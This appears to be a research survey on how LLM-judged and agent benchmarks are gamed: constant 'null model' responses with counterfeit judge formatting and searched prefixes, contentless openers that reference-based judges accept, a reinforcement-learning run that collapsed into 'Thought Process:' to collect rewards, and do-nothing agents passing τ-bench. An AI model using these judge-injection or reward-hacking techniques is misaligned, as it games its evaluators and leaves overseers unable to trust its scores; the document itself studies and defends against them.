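The margin on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the confidence intervals, so the null model tied for first place. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model beat the 78.5% length-controlled win rate of the best entry that the maintainers had not verified, but fell just short of that entry's 77.6% raw win rate.

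The same judge accepted fewer than 1% of the responses that used the persuasive texts but about 77% of those that used the best structured text. An auditor who had tried only plain dummies would have concluded that the judge was sound. Because the structured text was designed to defeat the judge, the 77% figure is little evidence of how often the judge wrongly prefers an honest model's bad answers.

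A dishonest developer could also cheat with a real model. Zheng and colleagues attached their text to GPT-3.5's ordinary answers, and tuning raised the win rate above 90%. Such an entry would be harder to notice because its responses differ from one another and begin with a genuine answer.

### Why length control raised the score

Length control added 17 points to the structured text's win rate on AlpacaEval and almost 10 to that of the version with the prefix, even though it was meant to make the benchmark harder to game. Zheng and colleagues attribute these gains to the text's short length.

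The length correction can favor the fixed text, which is shorter than most reference answers and so usually has a negative d. If the text loses more often when the reference answer is especially long, the regression estimates a positive φ and attributes part of the losses to brevity. Setting the length term to zero removes this estimated penalty. The correction more than doubles the structured text's odds of winning, from 1.47 (0.595/0.405) to 3.31 (0.768/0.232).

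This adjustment makes sense for an honest but terse model, because a fuller version of the same answer might have won. The null model's text, however, would not answer the request at any length.

Dubois and colleagues had anticipated a related trick, in which a developer cuts a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaves its best ones at full length. Every loss then coincides with a short answer, so the regression attributes the losses to length and overestimates how often the model would win at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model's weakness first. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

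The correction can also be too generous to honest short answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared AlpacaEval's scores with human judgements of GPT-4 under different prompts. Concise answers won 10.8% of comparisons according to human judges, 16.0% by the raw win rate and 35.2% with length control. For detailed answers, the figures were 61.6%, 65.8% and 54.1%, so the raw rate was again closer to human opinion. Length control can misjudge entries of unusual length and still improve the correlation with Chatbot Arena, because that correlation is based on the ranking of many models answering in their normal style.

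### Weaker judges and the role of instruction-following

To test whether only GPT-4 had this weakness, Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval experiment with four open models as judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the same reference model. The last column shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo's real answers did under each judge.

| Judge | Structured text alone | With the searched prefix | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
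|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.9% | 95.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.4% | 95.1% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.7% | 99.9% | 57.8% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 95.3% | 43.9% |

The counterfeit layout was very effective on GPT-4 but barely worked on these judges. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these judges are worse at following instructions and therefore less likely to follow counterfeit ones. In a comparison of several judges, the text worked better on those that scored higher on AlpacaEval themselves, which was the measure of instruction-following. If this explanation is right, more capable judges could be easier to deceive this way.

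The evidence for this explanation is limited. The researchers wrote the text with GPT-4 in mind, so it may work on GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The larger Llama model agrees with human judgements far more often than the smaller one (68.8% against 56.0%), yet the structured text won less often when the larger model was the judge. In one of the two positions, the text raised the larger model's probability of choosing the null model, which fits the explanation better. The judges also differed in position preference, with GPT-4 favouring the first response, the larger Llama model favouring the last, and the smaller one hardly favouring either.

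The search defeated all four open judges, so their weak instruction-following gave them no lasting protection. The search ran for 8,192 steps against the Llama judges, over 20 times as many as against GPT-4. Keeping the test instructions secret did not help much either. When Zheng and colleagues let the search use them, the win rates under the Llama judges rose only from about 95% to more than 99%.

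A text tuned for one judge may fail on another. Under GPT-3.5, the structured text won 13.5% of comparisons and the version with the prefix won only 0.4%. Benchmark maintainers could therefore block a known text by changing the judge, but an attacker who could query the new judge could repeat the search.

### Defences that failed

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether publishing only reworded versions of the judge's prompt would protect a benchmark. ChatGPT wrote four such versions, and the search tuned a prefix on them with Llama-3-8B as the judge. On the real prompt, which the search had not used, the null model still reached a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%. But the reworded prompts kept the original's headings, field names and labels. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the wording secret is a poor defence, but it did not test whether keeping the layout secret would work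 better. Hiding the layout might matter more with GPT-4 as the judge, where imitating it accounted for most of the null model's success.

The second defence was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish usually has a high value. Zheng and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 over stretches of 32 tokens and set the limit at the highest value among the reference model's answers, so that the filter would accept all of them. The structured text consists mostly of ordinary words and formatting, so it stayed below the limit and kept its win rate of 76.8%. A similar filter had done better against the phrases found by Raina and colleagues, who reported F1 scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of flagged texts that are attacks.

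Two further defences had some effect. Reminding the judge in its prompt to prioritise the first instruction lowered the length-controlled win rate from 76.8% to 62.5%, which would still have beaten the best verified entry. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the input, reduced it to almost zero in two of its three versions. But the win rate of GPT-4o's honest answers also fell to nearly zero, even when only 1.25% of the characters were changed.

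### Newer judges and later defences

In the pull request *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), the researchers asked to add their null model to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. Yann Dubois, a maintainer, first assumed that they had tuned the text on AlpacaEval's own instructions and said that such a submission would normally be unacceptable. The researchers explained that they had used other instructions and offered to mark the entry as a security test. Dubois accepted it on 23 October 2024, on condition that its name included "adversarial" and that the text was public. The label keeps readers from mistaking the entry for a real model, but it does not stop others from using the method.

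AlpacaEval's developers have since given the benchmark little attention. OpenTrain, a website that checks whether research code is ready to run, recorded on 2 August 2026 that the code had last been updated 358 days earlier.

No published study appears to have rerun the constant response on any of the three benchmarks with a judge from 2025 or 2026, so its performance against current judges is unknown. The closest test is RobustJudge, a framework that Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Its 15 attacks include the null model study's search method and an empty response. However, most of the attacks modify a weak answer to a particular task instead of submitting one text for every task, and the paper compares all 15 only on machine translation, with four judges.

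RobustJudge shows that newer judges can still be manipulated. Li and colleagues tried seven attacks on ten judges that gave marks, and counted an attack as successful if the mark rose relative to the measured quality of the text. On average, attacks succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-5 and 92% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Many of these successes were small. The average gain was 12% of the full range of marks for GPT-5 and 26% for gpt-oss-120B. Neither reasoning models nor models trained specifically as judges were consistently safer.

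The strongest attack, which combines several kinds of injected instruction, succeeded about 95% of the time against judges that scored responses. Having judges compare the altered weak answer with a good reference answer helped only partly, as they still failed to choose the reference 51% of the time.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affected how often attacks succeeded, though no existing prompt was safest for every judge. One attack fakes the completion of the original task, much as the null model's text does. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it succeeded in 37.5% of comparisons under a plain prompt and 96.3% under Arena-Hard's. With Llama-3.1-8B, it never succeeded under Arena-Hard's prompt but succeeded in 73.3% of comparisons under one from Google. Li and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's prompt part by part to resist this attack, which reduced its success rate against Mistral-7B to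 14.2%.

An obvious remedy for counterfeit formatting is to separate the response clearly from the judge's instructions. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One puts boundary markers around the response. The other adapts StruQ, a method that places trusted instructions and untrusted text in separate fields and removes reserved markers from the untrusted text. They compared these with six other defences on machine translation. The last column of the table shows how well each defence preserved the judge's normal function. For filters, this is the share of harmless responses they let through, and for the other defences it is how well they preserved the judge's usual marks.

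| Defence | Change in attack success, in points | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the response | +1.4 | 93% |
| Separate fields, adapted from StruQ | −6.5 | 84% |
| Instructions repeated after the response | +4.1 | 92% |
| Warning in the instructions | +2.1 | 93% |
| Perplexity filter | −32.0 | 43% |
| Perplexity filter on short stretches | −38.1 | 40% |
| A language model that looks for attacks | −32.4 | 67% |
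| Splitting the text into different tokens | −42.9 | 30% |

The first four changed little, and their effects varied across language pairs by about as much as the average change. The rest blocked many attacks but also disrupted much of the judge's ordinary work. The language-model detector offered the best balance but still rejected a third of harmless responses. None of these results comes from tests on the null model's text. Removing reserved markers could work better against an attack that depends on imitating them than against attacks that rely on persuasion, but this hasn't been tested.

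Later work also finds that defences are incomplete. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity checks, instruction filters and content moderation each miss a significant share of attacks on LLM judges, and that combining defences helps but does not solve the problem. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and described dedicated research on judge security as scarce.

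There is one sign of progress among judges that are given a correct answer for comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such judges often accept near-empty replies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 degenerate texts on seven such judges and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the texts. Those texts did not imitate AlpacaEval's prompt, so the result cannot show whether a newer judge would resist the null model.

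## Empty answers accepted by judges that hold the correct answer

The null model succeeded against judges that had to form their own opinion of each response. Reference-based judging looks much safer, because the judge also receives the correct answer and only has to check the response against it. The judge should always reject a blank response, or one that announces a solution and then stops, because neither contains an answer to compare.

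Benchmark designers use judges that hold the correct answer because simple rules miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject about 14% of correct answers on average. The benchmark paper *KCSAT-ML* (2026) describes it as standard practice to give the judge the correct answer and ask for a verdict. Its judge, GPT-5, agreed with rule-based grading on 99.31% of the 70,431 attempts that rules could also grade. But those were ordinary attempts at an answer, and a judge that grades them well may still accept a response that contains no answer.

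### A training run that collapsed into openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that this flaw surfaced while Qwen2.5-7B was being trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model answers questions, a scorer marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more frequent. The scorer was a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was about ten times larger than the model being trained and had the correct answers.

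During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the finished model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:". Nearly all the other replies were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct. Training had turned a working model into something close to a null model, but the reported reward did not show this.

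### Ten responses without content

The researchers then tested judges directly with ten fixed responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each should score zero, so any acceptance is an error by the judge.

The questions came from five datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH contains harder school mathematics, and AIME contains competition problems. The multi-subject set and NaturalReasoning cover many fields. The judges included general models and specialised ones trained to check answers. All the general models received the same prompt, with an instruction to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows false acceptance rates as percentages, averaged over the ten responses.

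| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
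| General-Verifier (specialised) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

How often a judge accepts an empty answer depends on the dataset and the response. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest rate in the table on the multi-subject set, but on MATH it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. The averages don't show how widely rates vary between responses. General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions and a full stop on 1.3%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma on 0.3% of questions and the promise to work step by step on 53.6%. An auditor who tried one response on one dataset could have concluded that the same judge was sound or badly broken, depending on which they picked.

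Banning these ten responses would not help much either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to the three English openers, then tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted them on 26% of GSM8K questions on average, slightly more than its average for the original ten.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones on ordinary responses, the usual way to validate it, did not reveal the problem because those responses almost always contain an answer. On 500 ordinary responses, Cohen's kappa for agreement with human annotators was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet across the five datasets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two thirds of the contentless responses and GPT-4o about 15%.

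### Judge size and the question in the prompt

Larger judges do not reliably accept fewer contentless responses. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest in its family, but its kappa with human annotators was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. This pattern comes from one family of models. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA3 both accepted more than three quarters of the responses.

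The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution, leaving the response out of it. They noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. If the explanation is right, a judge that cannot see the question should make fewer such mistakes, so they removed it from the prompt:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
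|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The rates fell almost everywhere, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The 72-billion-parameter model still accepted half of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning, and something else would have to account for those errors. Removing the question also makes judging harder outside mathematics, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

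The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who ran a similar test at about the same time. They paired 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of these on average. Their standard prompt for general models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The same model accepted a similar share, 2.8%, on MATH when the question was left out.

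### Reasoning, voting and direct verdicts

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict, and taking the majority of several verdicts, often improves accuracy on ordinary answers. The combination had no consistent effect on contentless responses. With five reasoned verdicts per response, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 51% to 5% on the multi-subject set but rose from 88% to 96% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B did worse on every dataset, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%. LLaMA3-8B's rate on AIME fell from 82% to about 8%. The researchers always applied reasoning and voting together, so it is impossible to tell from their results which of the two caused a given change.

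Voting alone is a weak defence because it reinforces whichever verdict the judge already tends to give, so it helps only where that verdict is right. If a judge accepts a particular blank answer with probability 0.8 each time, independently, at least three of five verdicts will accept it 94% of the time. If the probability is 0.2, the majority will accept it only 6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues came to prefer judges that give a verdict without reasoning first. Two versions of xVerify, a specialised judge that works this way, accepted at most about 1% of the main types of worthless answer they reported. General-Verifier, which reasons first, accepted up to 28.5%. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chance to influence the judge. But a direct verdict isn't enough to protect a judge, because the general models in the first table also answered only "yes"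 or "no". xVerify's training to separate right answers from wrong ones probably matters at least as much.

### Training a judge on truncated solutions

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this problem by training judges on many responses that begin well but contain no answer. The researchers started from an existing set of 160,000 training examples, each with a question, a correct answer, a response and a verdict. They drew 20,000 of its questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically states only what the problem asks for. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original examples, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set to produce judges called Master-RMs.

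Although none of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average, and the 32-billion-parameter version 0.8%. Their highest single rates, 2.9% and 5.4%, both came from NaturalReasoning. The smaller judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so the training did not make the judges reject everything.

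Most of the improvement, however, came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples, had reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of what remained, including a rate of about 11% for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning.

A judge that almost never accepts a set of fixed responses may still fail when a model trains against it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty scorers, note that the Master-RMs have been tested only on fixed responses. They also describe a similar remedy that researchers did test with models training against the judge, in which the judge was trained further on strings that had fooled it. Before this, five of ten training runs on MATH had collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The remedy prevented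 all eight collapses seen across two datasets, but a new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Which loopholes training will find

A training run does not exploit every flaw in its judge. Huang and colleagues trained a model with two small judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 steps the model learned to fool it with a single brace or long stretches of gibberish. The model did not learn to fool the original judge, even though that judge had accepted 24% of symbol-only answers in the fixed test, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one.

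In their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a scorer errs than on whether the trained model can find and repeat the error. Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a measure they call exposure. Training can reinforce a worthless response only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × g × f

N is the number of responses the model writes per training step, g is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and f is the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training. An auditor can estimate g by sampling the untrained model, and f by giving the judge a typical example of the pattern with many different questions.

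Lyu and colleagues tested the measure with 14 patterns, most of them taken from Huang and colleagues, and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which wrote 256 responses per step. Without fine-tuning on the patterns, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts them all. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data in varying amounts before training it against a judge.

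In one set of runs, they added only two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors ranked them in opposite orders. The table shows two of these runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses (g) | Judge accepts (f) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
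| A | Bare claim to be correct | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Bare claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

For the first row, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 is about 3.3. In run A, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often than the winning pattern, but the model rarely produced it. In run B, the model produced the losing pattern more often, but the judge usually rejected it. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs of this kind.

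It did equally well in the main experiment of 36 training runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited if its share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs.

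The acceptance rate alone was still a good guide to which patterns were at risk. When an exploited pattern was compared with an unexploited one from the runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time and the higher exposure 97% of the time. Exposure is mainly better for predicting which pattern comes first. A pattern that the judge accepts more readily can later overtake that one, as happened in several runs.

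Exploitation also required hard problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem eight times and compares each reward with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group, the boost to each accepted one is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

This is about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.7 at q = 0.64. On problems that the model seldom solves, a worthless response that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded one in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems. Exploitation occurred on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

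When the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern a run had exploited first, the model found another one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In three of the four runs with one blocked pattern, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit next.

All of this evidence comes from one small model trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers also had to plant the patterns, so the experiments show which known loophole a model will exploit first once it produces several, but not how often a model would produce them without help. A larger model might find loopholes outside the 14 patterns.

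### Newer judges

The same tests include two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2%. It readily accepted only a lone opening brace, on 84.7%, although its prompt left out the question and told it to reject nonsensical answers. A test that used only blanks and openers such as "Thought process:" might have missed this failure.

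A flaw like this affects training only if the model produces the brace often enough. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that one of their runs with Qwen3.6 would avoid the problem, because the brace made up just 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples. But a leaderboard entrant can submit the brace every time, which would score about 85% on problems like these.

Honest systems can also leave an answer blank, for example when they run out of tokens. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding hidden signals in tables, marks every empty answer as incorrect without consulting its judge. This rule takes almost no work to add and prevents the judge from accepting a blank answer, but an answer containing only a brace is not empty, so the judge would still have to reject it.

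## Agents that do nothing, list every answer or only claim success

In the previous section, a blank answer could pass only if a judge misread it, but many agent benchmarks have no judge. They compare the state an agent leaves with the correct final state. On some tasks that is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

### A refund that the agent should refuse

A τ-bench agent receives a company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing its database, while a language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the scorer runs the task's list of reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's copy matches. On some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text. The agent passes only if every check succeeds.

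In the refund task that Zhu and colleagues describe, a customer wants to cancel a flight with a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and turn the customer down, which leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text. The result therefore depends only on whether the agent changed anything:

| What the agent does | Database afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses | Unchanged | Pass |
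| Refuses for a reason it made up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Ends at once without a word | Unchanged | Pass |
| Cancels the flight and pays the refund | Changed | Fail |

A do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks in this way, the 38% reported at the start. It passes 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues compare the airline result with a GPT-4o agent's 35%, but the comparison depends on which GPT-4o result one picks. The leaderboard on the *τ-bench* project page lists GPT-4o at 42.0% with the standard tool-calling interface, and at 36.5% and 32.5% with two other prompting methods.

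The do-nothing agent has a much clearer lead on pass^k, the benchmark's measure of consistency. Pass^k is the chance that an agent passes all k attempts at the same task, averaged over all tasks. Real agents' scores fall as k rises because their behavior varies between attempts, while the do-nothing agent always behaves the same way, so its score stays at 38%.

| Airline agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
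|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o, tool calling | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Do-nothing agent | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

From k = 2 onwards, the do-nothing agent beats every agent with a result on that page.

Later models did better, though some still scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by Princeton University's HAL project, the top score is 56%, and 13 of the 26 entries are below 38%. The lowest, an entry using DeepSeek R1, passed 5 of the 50 tasks (10%), so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that tries to help can easily fail these tasks by doing something it shouldn't.

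### Listing every answer

The scorer's second weak point is that it checks for required text with a substring search, which ignores everything else in the message. Zhu and colleagues exploited this with an agent that outputs the entire database. Printing data changes nothing, so the agent still passes the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. It also passes tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database, which adds 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. In total, it passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

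On the airline tasks, an agent that lists the data passes only one more task than an agent that does nothing, so doing nothing earns nearly all of the 40%. On the retail tasks, listing the data raises the score by more than half. An agent that read out the database to one customer would also reveal every other customer's details, but the scorer doesn't check for that.

Checking only whether a response contains the required text is less reliable when that text is short. If the required text is "4", a random response may contain it by chance, and a response saying that the answer is not 4 will contain it too. Requiring the whole response to match would prevent this but would also reject a correct answer written as a sentence. It is safer to ask agents for the final answer in a fixed format and compare only that part.

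WebArena also uses substring searches, so an agent can pass some of its tasks by copying out everything on a website. A do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks because some tasks have no answer, and the LLM judge accepts an empty reply when the stored reference is "N/A". The silent agent on τ-bench at least leaves the database in the right state, but this one never gives the required answer, which is that the task is impossible.

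The same judge makes mistakes with real answers. For one question, about the time needed to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, the reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's scoring faults together inflate agents' results by 1.4–5.2%.

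### What a score of 60% leaves unknown

When an agent can pass many tasks by doing nothing, a single score is a poor measure of its performance on the rest. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, a score of 60%. Doing nothing is enough to pass 19 of the 50, so the agent may have passed anywhere from 11 to 30 of the 31 tasks that require action.

If the agent passed all 19, it passed only 11 of the other 31, or 35%. If it passed none of the 19, it passed 30 of the 31, or 97%. In general, let S be the agent's score and b the share of tasks that inaction can pass. The agent's success rate s on the remaining tasks satisfies

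(S − b)/(1 − b) ≤ s ≤ S/(1 − b)

where a lower bound below 0 counts as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. Here the bounds are 0.22/0.62 and 0.60/0.62.

The agent at one end never grants a forbidden refund but fails most customers who have a valid request, while the agent at the other end handles almost every valid request but also gives in to every customer it should refuse. A leaderboard would give both the same score. Even the 56% at the top of the Princeton leaderboard is consistent with any success rate from 29% to 90% on the other tasks.

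The correction formula in the first section would lower 60% to 35%, the bottom of the range. It assumes that the scorer accepts the agent's failures as often as the dummy's, which here means that the agent passes all 19 tasks whether or not it solves them. This assumption is cautious, and the DeepSeek R1 entry shows how wrong it can be.

Anyone with the results for each task can remove the uncertainty by running a do-nothing agent once to identify the 19 tasks. The leaderboard can then report two success rates instead of one.

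### When doing nothing is right

τ-bench should keep its refusal tasks, because an agent that can issue refunds has to know when not to, and real agents often get this wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without extra safeguards, the agents changed the database when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones.

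Comparing states catches this error well. Im and a second annotator labelled 120 conversations by hand and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The benchmark's own scorer marked all 11 as failures. An LLM judge that read the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation against the rules, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. The strongest judge passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the airline's and shop's rules, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

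Im's labels also show that the do-nothing score is a poor guide to how the benchmark's scorer treats ordinary agents. Across both domains, the annotators thought the agent had handled the request badly in about 43% of conversations. The scorer wrongly passed 7.0% of all conversations, or roughly 16% of these failures. It wrongly failed 11.2% of all conversations, or roughly 20% of those the annotators accepted.

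The scorer's flaw, then, is that it does not distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. Im's study includes a simpler check that has the same weakness by design. It labels the result a "correct refusal" whenever a task calls for no change and the agent makes none, so a silent agent would earn the label too. This check wrongly passed 21.6% of all conversations, three times as many as the benchmark's scorer.

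*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, recommends running a trivial baseline before publication and removing any group of tasks that it solves. On τ-bench, this rule would remove the refusal tasks, which are the only test of restraint. CFAgentBench also has a better approach, which its full design uses in 278 tasks that involve payments, payroll, electronic signatures or official filings. In these tasks, the agent should prepare the final step without carrying it out, and the grader checks for a prepared action that matches the intended one. An agent fails if it carries out that step or does nothing.

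A refusal leaves no such trace in an airline's database, so the scorer would have to look at the conversation. A program can confirm that the agent looked up the ticket, because the harness records every tool call, but checking that the agent gave the customer the right reason probably takes an LLM judge. Im's results suggest that such a judge would be lenient. That does little harm if the agent must also pass the database check, since a second condition can only remove passes. The harm would come from wrong rejections, and Im's basic judge wrongly failed just 1.8% of conversations.

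### How later versions of τ-bench handle it

The τ-bench project page now sends users to τ²-bench, which it says includes code fixes. However, τ²-bench kept the rule that lets a silent agent pass. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), version 0.2.0, from October 2025, still scored airline and retail tasks by the final state of the database and any required text.

Sierra, the company that develops *τ-Bench*, released a third version in March 2026 and announced more than 75 task fixes on the benchmark's page. The fixes remove incorrect reference actions, clarify instructions, repair impossible constraints and add missing fallback behaviour. *SABER* (2025) had identified many of the problems, including retail tasks that told the agent to use "the credit card" of a customer who had several, and contradictory booking rules in the airline tasks. These faults mostly make tasks harder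 to pass than they should be. Sierra's summary does not mention agents that pass by doing nothing.

The new version adds an LLM judge to retail that assesses statements about the conversation, which could include whether the agent explained a refusal. Only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have such statements, and the database check alone decides the result on the other 74. Scoring for airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent did best, still uses the database and required text.

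One rule in τ²-bench offers limited protection by scoring a run zero unless the agent or the customer ended the conversation. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) found that handing the customer to a human counts as a proper ending. An agent that immediately hands over every customer would satisfy this rule and leave the database unchanged, so it should still pass refusal tasks that have no required text.

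Princeton's leaderboard addresses task quality separately. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Tasks were excluded for faults such as wrong answer keys and reference actions that break the airline's rules, but not for letting an agent pass by doing nothing, so sound tasks that call for a refusal may well remain in the clean set.

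Other benchmarks reuse the scoring rule. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), published in November, includes 50 airline cases from τ²-bench and keeps the original reward unchanged so that the results stay comparable. An LLM judge also rates whether the agent followed the airline's rules, but this rating doesn't count toward the score.

Real models sometimes return empty responses too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of 150 airline trials with an empty response. The model may have done useful work before that point, so it was not equivalent to a do-nothing agent. Still, *J-tau* corrects the scoring and concludes that τ-bench inflates the scores of such models.

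### Constant predictions under averaged error

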